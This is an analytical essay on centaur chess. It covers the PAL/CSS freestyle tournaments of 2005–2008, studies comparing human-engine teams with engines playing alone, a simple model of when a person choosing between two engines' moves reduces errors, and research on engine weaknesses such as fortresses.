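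The main freestyle events were the eight PAL/CSS tournaments of 2005 to 2008, also held on Playchess. The PAL Group of Abu Dhabi, which developed the chess computer Hydra, sponsored them with the magazine *Computerschach und Spiele*. The first tournament offered about $20,000 in prizes, including $10,000 for the winner, and later ones usually offered $16,000 in total. Teams entered under nicknames, so spectators often did not know who was playing.

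| Tournament | Winning team | People behind it |
|---|---|---|
| First | ZackS | Steven Cramton and Zackary Stephen |
| Second | Zor_champ | The sponsor of the Hydra project |
| Third | Rajlich | Vasik Rajlich, Iweta Radziewicz and Michal Krasenkow |
| Fourth | Xakru | Jiri Dufek and Roman Chytilek |
| Fifth | Flying Saucers | Dagh Nielsen |
| Sixth | Rajlich | Vasik and Iweta Rajlich (formerly Radziewicz) |
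| Seventh | Ibermax | Anson Williams |
| Eighth | Ultima | Eros Riccio |

Only the Rajlich team won twice. Nickel reported in *Xakru is the new Freestyle Champion* that the Czech pair who won the fourth tournament had come only tenth in its preliminary stage. ChessBase reported that none of the earlier champions reached the eighth final. Some of that turnover is to be expected when each final has only a few games.

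### How two amateurs won in 2005

The first PAL/CSS tournament began on 28 May 2005 with a qualifier of 48 entrants from 20 countries. Grandmasters, international masters and leading computer teams joined for the main round, in which each side had an hour per game plus 15 seconds per move. A team called ZackS won the qualifier with 6 points out of 7 and the main round with 6.5 out of 8, both times by a full point.

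Its spokesman described himself as a 24-year-old statistician named Zachary. Interviewed in ChessBase's *Hydra misses the quarter-finals of Freestyle tournament* (2005), he declined to say who was helping him. He said his main qualification was having played more than 10,000 games with computer engines on Playchess.

ZackS then won three knock-out matches, each of four games before any tie-break. Its opponents were:

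- Jörg Blauert, an international master with a computer, in the quarter-final;
- Vladimir Kosyrev, a grandmaster rated 2542 with a computer, in the semi-final;
- Vladimir Dobrov, a grandmaster, with computers and a colleague rated above 2600, in the final.

By then many spectators suspected that Kasparov was secretly producing the moves, which he denied when ChessBase asked. The team turned out to be two amateurs from New Hampshire, Cramton and Stephen. ChessBase's *Dark horse ZackS wins Freestyle Chess Tournament* (2005) gave Cramton's American rating as 1685 and Stephen's as 1398, though the players put Stephen's at 1381. It also noted that some of their opponents were rated 1000 points higher. Without computers, a player rated 1000 points below an opponent can expect to score about one point in 300 games.

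In *PAL / CSS report from the dark horse's mouth* (2005), Stephen and Cramton described how they had worked. They had three ordinary computers, one of which belonged to Cramton's father:

| Computer | Engine it usually ran |
|---|---|
| AMD 3200+ | Fritz 8 or Junior 7 |
| Pentium, 2.8 GHz | Shredder 8 |
| Pentium, 1.6 GHz | Junior 7 |

The players usually started with three or fewer candidate moves, which they chose from experience with the type of position or because the engines agreed on them. Each player then analysed different variations on his own. When one found a promising continuation, they examined it together and compared the engines' evaluations, mainly those of Shredder and Fritz.

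They had learned how each engine evaluated particular kinds of position, and they believed this knowledge was one of their main strengths. They also tried to correct for the horizon effect, an engine's failure to detect consequences just beyond its search depth. A player who suspects this can play the variation forward on the computer and have the engine search again from the later position.

They had the most trouble with very complex positions, which an hour was often too short to resolve. In the second game against Blauert they spent a long time considering a knight sacrifice without reaching a clear conclusion. They chose another line and soon thought their position was probably lost. In the next game they had the advantage, but they argued about what to do, missed the best continuation and let him equalise.

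### The decisive game

Cramton and Stephen won the final 2.5–1.5 by winning the third game and drawing the other three.

In the first game Dobrov played the Najdorf Variation, a popular line of the Sicilian Defence, with a move order that ZackS could not exploit. When he repeated the Najdorf in the third game, they switched to a line that Stephen had tested in hundreds of engine games. At move 7 they chose to retreat a bishop rather than castle because they guessed, correctly, that Dobrov would then play the variation Stephen knew best.

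At move 16 ZackS advanced a pawn to f6, an idea Stephen had found in a correspondence game a few months earlier. The opening books rated the position as acceptable for Black because White had usually retreated a bishop there instead. With 15 seconds added after each move, ZackS now had two minutes more than at the start of the game. Dobrov was down to about 54 minutes.

At move 23 they overruled the engines. Almost every engine recommended advancing a pawn to h3, but ZackS moved the queen to e3 so that Black would have to misplace his own queen before he could advance his centre pawns. ZackS played h3 on the next move, so the disagreement was partly about the order of moves. At move 27 Fritz 8 still rated Black's position slightly better. Seven moves later, according to Stephen, almost any engine would have shown a forced win for White. Either Fritz's evaluation was wrong or Black made a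 mistake in between.

ZackS showed the same independence in a quarter-final game against Blauert, whose king was exposed. The spectators' engines predicted that White would move a rook to e1 at move 30. ZackS, playing White, moved the other rook to g5 first and played the predicted move three turns later. Dieter Steinwender, commenting in ChessBase's *Scintillating chess in the PAL-CSS Freestyle tournament* (2005), thought the move to e1 was much stronger by then. Blauert resigned after move 35.

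These games show that the two amateurs did more than copy Fritz or Shredder, but we can't tell from them how often overruling the engines helped, because the winners and the commentator chose which games to discuss. In the final, much of the advantage also came from preparation before the game.

### Did computers lose to teams in 2005?

Many people had expected one of the two Hydra machines to win. Hydra Chimera, with 16 processors, played without human help under the name Zor_champ. It scored 3.5 out of 8 and came 24th in the main round. Hydra Scylla had 32 processors and some human help, and came 16th with 4 out of 8. The developers blamed Scylla's result partly on a new version that they had installed two days before the event and had not fully tested.

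Before the semi-finals, ChessBase concluded that titled players with computers were generally much stronger than even vastly superior hardware without human help. Six of the eight quarter-finalists were teams with titled players, but this was roughly their share of the field. Of the 43 entrants who started the main round, 11 had come through the qualifier, and the rest, about three quarters, had entered directly as titled players or leading computer teams.

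Hydra's results are also weak evidence for the value of human help. Scylla had some human help and twice as many processors as Chimera, yet it scored only half a point more. Neither machine scored more than half of the possible points, and a poor score over eight games may be due to chance.

Dieb Fritz, a four-processor server that ran versions of Fritz and Shredder without human help, did better, reaching the quarter-finals before losing to Kosyrev. In the game that ChessBase published from that match, Dieb Fritz's pawns became fixed on dark squares and shut in its own dark-squared bishop. Kosyrev exchanged most of the other pieces and won the ending. Steinwender thought Kosyrev might already have foreseen this ending at move 17, and doubted that a computer could have planned so far ahead. Althöfer had wanted a person to supply this kind of strategic plan.

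Dieb Fritz is also the nearest thing to a control for ZackS, since it ran much the same engines on newer hardware. It scored 5 out of 8 in the main round, 1.5 points less than ZackS. Assuming no draws, that gap is less than one standard error of the difference between two such scores.

### Kasparov's "better process"

In his 2010 essay, Kasparov drew a much broader conclusion from the tournament: "Weak human + machine + better process was superior to a strong computer alone". He found it more remarkable that this combination was also superior to a strong human with a machine and an inferior process. He thought the amateurs' skill at directing their computers had overcome the grandmasters' understanding of chess and the greater computing power of other entrants.

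ZackS was almost certainly a strong team. Its 12.5 points from 15 games in the qualifier and main round correspond to a lead of about 280 rating points over its average opponent, with a standard error of about 120 if each game counts as a win or a loss. A team no stronger than its opponents would rarely score so well. But the result only compares ZackS with its opponents, many of whom also used engines, and does not show how much Cramton and Stephen added to the play of their three computers.

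The comparison with grandmasters is less well supported. ZackS beat three titled opponents in a row, the last of them by a single win. Kasparov inferred largely from these losses that the grandmasters' process was worse. Nobody had measured the quality of their processes, and most of the quarter-finalists were reluctant to describe their methods.

"Weak human" is also a questionable description of Cramton and Stephen. They had low ratings for playing alone, but those ratings did not measure their knowledge of engines or their months of opening research. It would be hard to separate their working method from what they knew. Their method was also sometimes disorderly. Stephen changed his operating system the day before the main round and got everything working only half an hour before it began. He called the first two rounds "very lucky".

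The following year came close to being a second trial of the method, but Stephen did not use it throughout. Nickel reported that Stephen had already missed the final when, in the last round of the main event, he let Shredder 9 play by itself with an opening book he had prepared. It lost to Wieslaw Niewiadomski, who played as a centaur. One game can't settle whether ZackS would have done better with two people consulting three engines.

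The 2005 tournament therefore supports the narrower claim that two players with low ratings could use engines well enough to beat grandmasters who also had engines. We would need statistical tests that include more than the winners to learn whether such players usually do as well.

### Who won the second tournament?

In 2006 the organisers cut teams' time to 45 minutes per game and five seconds per move, and engines did much better. Nickel (2006), in *Freestyle tournament*, counted 146 entrants in the main round in March. Nearly 100 were centaurs, 24 let an engine play every game, and 25 switched between the two. Some centaurs switched to escape the stress, and some people running engines stepped in because they were unhappy with the results.

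Vigi Varkey, a programmer unknown in the chess world, won the main round with 7.5 points out of 8. He let the engine Rybka play without human help on an ordinary Pentium computer. Two other entrants running Rybka without human help reached the eight-team final. Engines that played every game alone made up 16% of the entrants but took at least three of the eight places in the final.

Zor_champ won the 2006 final. The Hydra machine that played alone had used that name in 2005, and Nickel's preview of the 2006 final again described Zor_champ as Hydra, now on 64 parallel processors. By that description, an engine won the tournament. But Nickel's *Zor_champ wins Second PAL/CSS Freestyle Tournament* also calls the winner the Hydra team, without saying how much Hydra's owner had intervened.

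Nickel gave a different account before the next tournament. In *Before the 3rd PAL/CSS Freestyle Tournament on June 16-18*, he wrote that one had to assume Zor_champ had used several engines critically rather than relying completely on Hydra, and concluded that its owner "played as a centaur". That October, Nickel still described this as a widespread rumour and said that the owner kept the details to himself.

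So the winner was probably a centaur, but nobody outside the team had confirmed it. Centaurs won all eight titles if it was, or seven if Hydra played alone. Either way, the overall winner had far more powerful hardware than Varkey, who finished outside the top three. Vasik Rajlich, who had written Rybka, came second with his team, and an unassisted Rybka came third.

Varkey's result in the final also suggests a disadvantage of playing without a person. He switched to a faster 64-bit version of Rybka, but according to Nickel his opponents had prepared for him. An engine with a known opening book may repeat the same moves, while a team can change its openings between rounds, as ZackS had done against Dobrov.

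### More time for the people

After the second tournament, the organisers restored the old time limit of an hour per game and 15 seconds per move to give people a larger part in the games. Nickel thought even a grandmaster needed time to find a plan that was not too risky against computers. Larger teams also ran short of time. Equidistance, a finalist with four people and six computers, did so constantly.

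At the slower pace, no engine playing alone reached the final of the third tournament, although about 30 had entered, according to ChessBase's *Who will be the next Freestyle Champion*. The extra time probably helped the centaurs, but they may also have changed software. Nickel had assumed that most centaurs in the second tournament used Fritz and Shredder, the engines they knew, while most of the engines playing alone were Rybkas. The engines' success that spring may therefore have come partly from Rybka's advantage over older programs, which the centaurs could remove by switching to Rybka.

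The Rajlich team won the third final with 5 points out of 7. It had a grandmaster, two international masters and the author of the engine Rybka, so its success cannot show whether chess knowledge or engine knowledge mattered more. In round 5 the team spent 31 minutes on one move, more than half its starting time. The runner-up, an American playing as Jazzled, won one game and drew the other six.

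Nickel (2006), in *Rajlich Team won the third Freestyle tournament*, reported that 75% of the games in the third tournament's final were draws, compared with 54% in the second. When draws are so common, one mistake can decide a team's place. Campolungo, a correspondence player from the Netherlands, twice dropped a piece on the wrong square with his mouse. The first slip turned an equal position into a lost one, and he finished last.

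Some finalists had computers that could run eight threads of calculation at once. Nickel still thought that people's positional ideas, especially those of the Rajlich team, had been decisive, and that human failures explained many of the mistakes. He was reporting on a competition he had played in himself, as Ciron, and he hoped that people would remain important in it. But Campolungo's mouse slips support his claim about human failures.

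Nickel (2007) reported in *Mission Control takes over in Freestyle Tournament* that a 32-processor machine playing alone came first among 112 entrants in the main round of the sixth tournament, in 2007. It came sixth in the final, which the Rajlich team won, according to Nickel (2007) in *Rajlich wins Sixth PAL/CSS Freestyle Tournament*. An unassisted engine had also led the main round of the second tournament and then failed to win the final. Opponents in the finals were stronger and had a chance to study the engine first, but two finals are a small sample.

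### Were the teams' moves better than the engines' moves?

A team's tournament standing depends on its opponents, opening preparation and hardware as well as the quality of its moves. Regan and colleagues instead examined the moves themselves, using 129 games from the finals of the fifth, sixth and eighth tournaments. They compared these with 84 games that a group of engine testers had run between seven of the strongest programs of 2007–08.

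Rybka 3, released after the last of these games, evaluated all the reasonable moves in every position to the same depth. A statistical model then used these evaluations to predict how often players of different ratings would choose each move. The estimated rating for a set of games is the one whose predictions best fit the moves the players chose.

| Games | All moves | Without moves after move 60 |
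|---|---|---|
| Freestyle finals, 2007–08 | 3106 (3078–3133) | 3112 (3084–3141) |
| Leading engines, 2007–08 | 2985 (2954–3016) | 3056 (3023–3088) |
| Best engines, 2013 | 3083 (3062–3105) | 3096 (3072–3120) |

The ranges in brackets extend two standard errors either side of the estimate. Over all moves, the teams were 121 points ahead of the engines of their time, equivalent to an expected score of about 67%.

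The engines' games were much longer, however. The cutoff at move 60 removed about 30 moves per game from the engines' sample, counting both sides' moves, but fewer than six from the teams'. The cutoff raised the engines' estimate by 71 points and hardly changed the teams', so more than half of the teams' lead came from the long endings of the engine games. The remaining lead was 56 points, which corresponds to an expected score of 58%. That lead is about 2.6 standard errors, which Regan and colleagues described as less than three-sigma significance, so the evidence that the teams had an advantage in the first 60 moves is fairly good but not overwhelming.

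Better equipment could account for some of those 56 points. Each engine used one processor core in the testers' games, whereas freestyle teams could use any number, and one finalist in the sixth tournament had 32 processors. The engines did have more time, with two hours for the first 40 moves. Still, the comparison isn't between a team and the same engines on the same computers.

Using Rybka 3 to grade the moves may also have favoured the teams. Many freestyle players used earlier versions of Rybka, and Rybka 3 may have favoured some of the same moves. Most of the seven programs in the comparison were competing engines. If one of them played a good move that Rybka 3 rated too low, the model would have counted it as a mistake. Grading the same games with an unrelated engine would show how much this affected the results.

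The best engines of 2013, playing alone, had almost caught up with the freestyle finalists. The gap was 23 points over all moves and 16 with the cutoff, and the ranges overlap.

### Teams played more forcing chess

Regan and colleagues also found a difference in style. They call a position forcing when only one move avoids a quick defeat or keeps an advantage. If an opponent attacks a player's queen and only one move saves it, nearly any competent player will find that move. In a quiet position with five almost equal moves, even a strong player will often choose a different move than the engine does.

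To measure this, they used the model to estimate how often an imaginary player rated 2500 would choose Rybka's first move in each set of positions. The player is the same for every set, so any difference must come from the positions. A higher percentage means that the positions were more forcing.

| Positions up to move 60 | Player rated 2500 | Player rated 3050 |
|---|---|---|
| Freestyle finals, 2007–08 | 54.9% | 65.7% |
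| Leading engines, 2007–08 | 51.7% | 62.2% |
| Best engines, 2013 | 48.9% | 58.9% |

The teams and the engines of their time differ by about three percentage points for either imaginary player, and the error ranges do not overlap. Playing strength does not explain the difference, because the engines of 2013 played at nearly the same estimated level as the teams but reached the least forcing positions of all.

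Regan and colleagues concluded that people had pushed the games towards a crisis earlier than the engines would have. They saw this as a general human habit of settling matters early, even when it might be better to keep several good options open. Engines playing alone tended to wait longer. The freestyle teams could use the same programs, but they played more like people without computers.

This is almost the opposite of Althöfer's quiet play against Zugzwang in 1992. Freestyle teams had less reason to fear tactics, since their engines could check the calculations. A forcing line also leaves fewer replies to analyse, which helps a team with an hour for the whole game.

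Some of the difference may have come from the tournaments. Teams were playing for prize money in short finals, where an extra win could be worth thousands of dollars, and they could steer towards sharp openings they had prepared. Test matches between engines offer no such incentive. The study did not test whether forcing play made the teams stronger, and they may have played well in spite of it.

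## Why can a weaker player improve on two stronger engines?

In 1992 both engines in Althöfer's 3-Hirn were about 300 rating points stronger than he was. Playing alone, he could have expected to score about one point in seven games against either. He could still improve their play because choosing between two moves is a smaller task than finding one. A player alone must find a good move among the more than 30 that are legal in a typical position, and check it for tactical flaws. The coordinator compares only two moves, and an engine has already searched for a refutation of each. Althöfer found this less tiring than ordinary chess. In 1985 he thought that even people who did not yet understand much about the game could do it, and that they might develop a feeling for good positions by watching what their choices led to.

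The coordinator also knows which positions to examine. If only one of the two engines has made a mistake, they must have proposed different moves. They can also disagree when neither is wrong, because many positions have several good moves. But the coordinator can ignore the positions in which the engines agree and spend his time on the other 16 or so in a 40-move game.

### A break-even model

A simple model can show when this helps. It is an illustration, and its numbers are assumptions rather than measurements. Call a move an error if it turns a won position into a draw or a loss, or a drawn position into a loss. Engine A is at least as strong as engine B. On any given move:

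- p(A) is the chance that only A errs;
- p(B) is the chance that only B errs;
- c is the share of A's errors that the chooser catches by playing B's move;
- f is the share of B's errors that the chooser wrongly adopts.

If both engines err, the team errs whatever the chooser does. Otherwise it errs when the chooser misses A's mistake or adopts B's:

**team's error rate = p(both err) + (1 − c) × p(A) + f × p(B)**

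Engine A alone errs at a rate of p(both err) + p(A). The team is therefore better than A alone when

**c × p(A) > f × p(B)**

The left side is the errors the chooser removes, and the right side is the errors they add. Suppose the chooser catches 70% of A's errors and adopts 30% of B's, and the engines err independently.

| A's error rate | B's error rate | Both err | Only A errs | Only B errs | Team's error rate |
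|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| 4% | 4% | 0.16% | 3.84% | 3.84% | 2.5% |
| 2% | 4% | 0.08% | 1.92% | 3.92% | 1.8% |
| 0.2% | 4% | 0.008% | 0.192% | 3.992% | 1.3% |

With two equal engines, the chooser removes more than a third of the errors. Over 40 moves, either engine alone would make 1.6 errors on average and the team about one. If the engines are equal, p(A) and p(B) are the same, so the team gains whenever c is greater than f. The chooser can be weaker than the engines, as long as they pick the better move more than half the time when one of the two is a mistake.

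If a coin flip decides between the engines, c and f are both 0.5, and the team's error rate is the average of the two engines' error rates. This fits the result of Althöfer's 1988 coin test.

When A errs half as often as B, the team's error rate of 1.8% is only slightly better than A's 2%. If the chooser accepted 35% of B's errors instead of 30%, the team would do worse than A alone.

In the third case, the team errs about six times as often as A alone. In 40-move games, A would make one error about every 12 games, while the team would make one every two games. The chooser is as skilled as before, but positions where only B errs are now about 21 times as common as positions where only A errs. To break even while still catching 70% of A's errors, the chooser could adopt at most about 3.4% of B's errors.

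A chooser in this position should overrule A only when very sure. Suppose that, with this caution, the chooser catches only 30% of A's errors but adopts only 1% of B's. The team's error rate is then 0.18%, slightly below A's 0.2%. The Max Planck Institute for Neurobiology of Behavior has reported a comparable result outside chess. Language models outperformed human experts at forecasting neuroscience results, yet adding a person to a team of models still improved its accuracy, but only when the method included confidence ratings.

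The 70% value for c is also probably too high in the third case. An engine that errs on one move in 500 has probably stopped making obvious mistakes, and its remaining mistakes are likely to be hard for a club player to recognise.

### Measured values from outside chess

Berger, Analytis and colleagues (2026), in *Beyond AI advice*, measured close counterparts of c and f in ten collections of judgments, such as whether a skin lesion was cancerous or a video was a deepfake. In their procedure, a person and an AI system judge each case independently. If they agree, their answer is the decision, and if they disagree, a second person who has not seen the AI's advice breaks the tie. They calculated the procedure's results from more than 41,000 recorded human decisions rather than running it live.

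In the model's terms, the AI is engine A, the first person is engine B and the second person is the chooser. The AI alone was wrong in 13% of cases, and the second person rejected its answer in 47% of those. The first person alone was wrong in 21% of cases, and the second person sided with the mistake in 29% of those. Multiplying each pair gives 6.1% on both sides of the inequality, so under the model this procedure would on average have been about as accurate as the AI alone. This is consistent with the results for individual collections. The procedure improved on the AI alone in some and only narrowed the gap to it in others.

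The second person caught fewer of the AI's mistakes than random guessing would have, because people, including the first person, tended to make the same mistakes on those cases. The AI was wrong in 23% of all cases. In roughly 10% of all cases, the first person was wrong too, and nobody checked the answer. If their errors had been independent, both would have been wrong in about 7% of cases. Some of the difference may come from averaging easy and difficult tasks together.

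### Errors that both engines share

In chess, too, engines' errors are not independent, because some positions are hard for every program and programmers borrow ideas from each other. Suppose two engines each err on 4% of moves, as in the first case, but half of each engine's errors occur in positions where the other also errs. With the same chooser, the team errs on 3.2% of moves instead of 2.5%, losing about half of its gain over a single engine.

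The clearest examples are fortresses, positions in which one side is far ahead in material but cannot break through the other side's defences, so the game is a draw with correct play. *Detecting Fortresses in Chess* (Guid and Bratko, 2012) gives an example from an endgame manual by the grandmaster Dvoretsky. White can capture Black's queen with a knight, and every leading program of the time chose to do so. Black recaptures with a pawn and soon closes the position completely. White then has a queen against a bishop but cannot break through.

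White could have won with a slow plan: first moving the queen to d2, then bringing up the king and rerouting the knight to win a pawn on a5. A 3-Hirn coordinator who knew this plan could not have used it, because any two of those programs would both have proposed the capture.

A person who is allowed to see the engine's evaluations can suspect that a position may not be won if the evaluation stops rising as the engine searches deeper. In a won position, it normally keeps rising because the program finds more of the progress towards checkmate. In the closed position, Rybka's evaluation stayed between 6.74 and 6.80 pawns at every depth from 2 to 20 half-moves. Guid and Bratko then tested 12 of Dvoretsky's fortresses with Rybka and Houdini, and in all 12 both programs' evaluations stayed practically the same from some depth onwards.

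Testing twelve fortresses doesn't measure how often the warning is false, which would require testing won positions too. Guid and Bratko describe one false alarm, in which an older version of Rybka gave the same evaluation, 4.92, to every won position with king and rook against king when it searched four or more half-moves deep. The positions were easy wins, but the evaluations didn't show which moves made progress. At a depth of 10 half-moves, the program failed to win 19 of 100 simulated games within the 50 moves that the rules allow without a capture or pawn move.

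A flat evaluation can also mean that the program has missed a breakthrough. In another of Dvoretsky's positions, White appears stuck but can win by sacrificing two of its three remaining pawns, starting with g4. At its normal settings, Rybka did not recommend this move even at a depth of 30 half-moves. When Guid and Bratko set it to calculate the exact value of every legal move, g4 became its first choice at a depth of 17. Ranking more moves usually weakens an engine, but it helped here because Rybka would otherwise have dropped the sacrifice too early.

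Such weaknesses may persist partly because of how developers test their programs. According to the LessWrong post *Generalisation isn't actually that important*, every change to Stockfish must pass a series of games that the program plays against itself. Fortresses are rare, so code that detects them has not improved the results enough to justify the extra complexity. If developers of other engines also keep only changes that win more games, their programs are likely to retain the same weaknesses. Althöfer wrote in 1985 that if 3-Hirns with different pairs of machines kept making the same type of error, this would point to a weak spot in chess programming generally.

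### Can a different kind of engine help?

Engines that work differently, as Althöfer's two Mephistos did, may share fewer errors, but this is not guaranteed. AlphaZero, a program from Google DeepMind, learned chess entirely by playing against itself and searches differently from Rybka. In *Diversifying AI*, Zahavy, Veeriah and colleagues (2023) tested a version of it on 53 positions that people had collected as examples that mislead engines, including many fortresses. It solved fewer than 4% at first and 96% after practising against itself from these positions, so it had failed largely because it lacked experience with them.

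*Mastering Chess with a Transformer Model* (2024) describes a game in which Leela Chess Zero, an open-source engine modelled on AlphaZero, had a lost position against Stockfish but built a fortress and drew. A player choosing between these two engines might therefore see them disagree in a position where two more similar programs would have made the same mistake.

Zahavy and colleagues also trained a team of AlphaZero players to prefer different kinds of positions. On difficult puzzles, several different players together found more solutions than the best player did in the same number of attempts. But the team's rules for choosing between their answers often missed a correct solution that one of the players had found. In the break-even model, more varied engines can share fewer errors, but the team benefits only if the chooser recognises the right move.

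The rule did better in whole games. The team's strongest player was about 30 rating points better than AlphaZero. Choosing a player for each opening, based on the players' results in other games from that opening, raised the lead to 50 points. Picking the best player with hindsight would have raised it to 60. The rule used hundreds of earlier games for each opening, but a person comparing two moves in a new middlegame has no similar record to rely on.

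However, an engine can misjudge a position and still play the right moves. In 2017 ChessBase published a puzzle from the Penrose Institute in which Black has a huge material advantage but all the black pieces are shut in. According to ChessBase's *On human and computer intelligence in chess (with solution!)*, the program Fritz examined 750 million positions and still evaluated the puzzle as a win for one side, although people easily see that White can draw. But Friedel (2017) pointed out in *Computer chess history* that engines defend White's position flawlessly. A chooser who overruled the engine because its evaluation was wrong could only have made its play worse.

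### Missing moves and broken plans

In the model, the chooser can play only one of the two moves that the engines propose. If both are errors, as when neither engine found the winning rook move against Boldt, the chooser has to play an error. The model counts this as a shared error even if the engines propose different moves. Their disagreement is then a signal to look closely, but either choice is still an error.

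It also treats each move as a separate decision. One engine may prepare an attack that the other abandons on the next move, so switching can produce moves that are reasonable individually but do not fit together. If this were a large problem, random switching should produce worse play than either engine alone. Althöfer's coin-toss experiment showed no such effect, though with 32 games it could have missed a loss of 50 rating points or more. Shoresh and Loewenstein (2025), in *Modeling the Centaur*, also found no such effect over many more games with two other programs, Maia and Leela. Their random mixture scored between the two.

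Zahavy and colleagues had less success when they switched players within a single search, so that different players evaluated different positions. Their rules for choosing a player may have been the problem, since using similar rules to pick one player before the search did no better than always using the strongest. Together, the results suggest that switching engines between moves does little harm. A good chooser may even use the switches to impose a plan that comes from neither engine, as Althöfer tried to do.

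### Correcting an engine by playing it against itself

The choosers described so far needed some ability to recognise a better move. Regan, who had studied the quality of play in freestyle tournaments, and Richard Lipton, another computer scientist, asked whether someone without that ability could correct an engine. Lipton had doubted that weak human players could help strong programs. *Playing Chess With the Devil* (Lipton and Regan, 2015) turned the question into a series of logic puzzles.

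In the first puzzle, a player called Alice has a program, X, that plays perfectly except in one position, where it turns a win into a loss. She doesn't know which position. For simplicity, every game ends in a win or a loss. Alice can't tell whether a position is won unless the game is nearly over, but she can make X play both sides from any position to the end and see who wins.

Before each move, Alice has engine X play a test game against itself after every legal move. Suppose she has three legal moves and X recommends the first. Her side loses the first game, wins the second and loses the third. A perfect program would not recommend a losing move when another one wins, so there must be an error somewhere. Lipton and Regan call this pattern an "error signature". Alice switches to a move that won its test game if the recommended move lost its own, and otherwise follows X's recommendation.

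This rule never turns a won position into a lost one. There are two cases to check:

- **X's recommendation is the error.** X has then used up its only error, so it plays every test game perfectly. The recommended move loses its game and at least one other move wins, so Alice switches to a winning move.
- **X's recommendation is correct.** Alice switches only if the recommended move nevertheless lost its test game. X must then have made its one error during that game. The alternative's test game contains no other error, so its win is genuine and Alice can safely play it.

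A single error could affect the results of both test games if they reached the same faulty position, but it couldn't make a winning move look lost in one game and a losing move look won in the other. An error always hurts the player whose turn it is, and in a given position that is always the same player. Lipton and Regan set aside the complication that one test game might pass through another's starting position.

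With 30 legal moves and 80 half-moves left, Alice needs about 2,400 engine moves to make one decision. At one second each, those moves would take 40 minutes. Freestyle teams did not have time for this, but Cramton and Stephen did something similar on a smaller scale when they picked a few candidate moves and played the variations forward.

Playing on also helps with fortresses. In the example from LessWrong, Stockfish gives White a winning advantage until someone plays the position out far enough for its search to reach the 50-move draw. A test game can therefore show that capturing the queen only draws. It may not reveal the winning alternative, because the engine would also have to find the slow plan with the king and knight during that game.

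### What a second program adds

In the second puzzle, X may err in two positions. Lipton and Regan call the errors related if one position can arise from the other without a further error in between. If Alice knows that the errors are related, she can make X play one game against itself and look for the error signature at every position. She then knows that X errs at the last position where the signature appears, or later. Lipton and Regan thought that she could use this to work out the right move, but did not prove it. The work also grows with the square of the game's length, because she now runs a set of test games at every position instead of at just one.

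If the errors are unrelated, the first rule can fail. Suppose X recommends a winning move but makes an error in the test game and loses. In a separate test game, after a losing move, X makes its other error while playing the opponent's side, and Alice's side wins. Alice sees the same pattern of results as before, so she switches and gives up the win.

The third puzzle adds a second program, Y. One of the two programs is perfect and the other may err in two positions, but Alice doesn't know which is which. She has two legal moves and makes each program play a test game against itself after both of them. These are the main combinations:

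| X's test games | Y's test games | What Alice does |
|---|---|---|
| First move wins | First move wins | Plays the first move, because one of these results comes from the perfect program |
| First move loses | First move loses | Plays the second move, because the first is certainly lost |
| Both moves win | Both moves lose | Plays either, because both moves have the same true result |
| First wins, second loses | First loses, second wins | Cannot decide |

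Lipton and Regan do not discuss the third row, but it causes no difficulty. In the last row, one program must be wrong about both moves. The two moves lead to separate parts of the game, so this cannot happen if the program's errors are related. With related errors, Alice can therefore always choose correctly, and her work grows only in proportion to the length of the game. If the errors may be unrelated, the last row is possible, and the test games give her no reason to prefer either program.

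Lipton and Regan left harder versions of the puzzle open, including one in which both programs may make several errors. They suspected that Alice could still play perfectly in that version but would not formally claim it, and they did not know how quickly the work would grow with the number of errors. They also proposed counting all errors along one line of play as a single error, which they considered a first step towards a realistic model. Real engines fit none of the solved puzzles, because no one can guarantee that either program is perfect, and in a fortress both may be wrong about the same move.

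A reader of the post raised a different objection. Combining several independent solutions often improves on any one of them, so the fair comparison is between Alice with her programs and an algorithm that combines the same programs. In the solved puzzles, Alice only follows a rule, which a computer could also follow. *Superior Computer Chess with Model Predictive Control, Reinforcement Learning, and Rollout* (2024) describes a related practical method, in which one engine supplies the opponent's expected reply to a move and another evaluates the resulting position. When the test games contradict each other, a person can go beyond the rule by recognising the better position or by knowing which engine tends to misjudge it.

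## How much chess must the person who chooses know?

Lipton and Regan's Alice could correct an engine by following a rule, without being able to judge a position. Players in real games have to use judgment, but they disagree about whether it has to be about chess.

Tyler Cowen, an economist who wrote about freestyle chess as a model for future jobs, thought great chess skill could be a handicap. In an interview quoted by Farnam Street, he said very good players are too tempted to override the computer. Nelson Hernandez played on Anson Williams's centaur team. In an article by Mike Cassidy, reposted on optum.co, he said chess knowledge was useful but not enough, and that good hardware and software mattered more than the person. By his account, nobody on the team was a ranked player, yet over four tournaments it won 23 games, drew 27 and lost one.

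The opposite view is that a person who can't tell a good position from a bad one has no basis for choosing. The early 3-Hirn games can't show which view is right, because Althöfer was an experienced tournament player.

### The same players with and without engines

Krakowski, Luger and Raisch (2023), in *Artificial Intelligence and the Changing Sources of Competitive Advantage*, compared the same people's results in centaur, engine and conventional tournaments. In an engine tournament the program plays the whole game, but a person has selected and tuned it. In 2017 the researchers collected the records of all official centaur and engine tournaments up to then, including the PAL/CSS events. They identified the players behind the nicknames and kept those who were FIDE members, which left 112 people from 39 national federations, with an average rating slightly above 1800. They then added these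 players' conventional tournament games from 2000 to 2017.

They measured chess skill by Elo rating, and skill with engines by a similar score based on a player's earlier centaur or engine tournaments. They then used a statistical model to estimate how each measure changed the odds of winning or losing a game rather than drawing it, allowing for the opponent's rating, the player's colour, the time limit and other factors. The table shows the effect of one extra point of the player's own rating, with p-values in brackets.

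| Form of chess | Games | Winning rather than drawing | Losing rather than drawing |
|---|---|---|---|
| Conventional | 4,929 | 0.0048 (<0.0001) | −0.0040 (<0.0001) |
| Centaur | 905 | 0.0001 (0.80) | −0.0009 (0.04) |
| Engine | 122 | −0.0208 (0.60) | −0.0273 (0.78) |

These coefficients are changes in the logarithm of the odds. In conventional chess, 100 extra rating points multiplied the odds of winning rather than drawing by about 1.6 and cut the odds of losing rather than drawing by a third. In centaur games, the same 100 points left the odds of winning almost unchanged and cut the odds of losing by about 9%. The estimates for engine tournaments are too imprecise to interpret.

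Krakowski and colleagues call the remaining effect of chess rating in centaur games negligible, a 0.01% lower risk of losing. But that figure appears to be for one rating point, whereas their figure for conventional chess is for 183 points, one standard deviation. A rating 183 points higher lowers the risk of losing by nearly two percentage points in centaur games, compared with 16 in conventional chess. Between a club player rated 1900 and a grandmaster rated 2500, the difference in centaur games would be about six percentage points.

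The effect of ordinary chess strength remained when Krakowski and colleagues added the engines' ratings to the model, and again when they added the players' earlier centaur results. Players also won slightly fewer centaur games against higher-rated opponents. These tests use overlapping sets of games, so they are not independent, but ordinary chess strength probably still helped a little, mainly by preventing losses. Their Bayesian comparison favoured a model with no such effect. However, such comparisons usually penalise a model for each factor it adds, and a small effect in 905 games may not outweigh the penalty.

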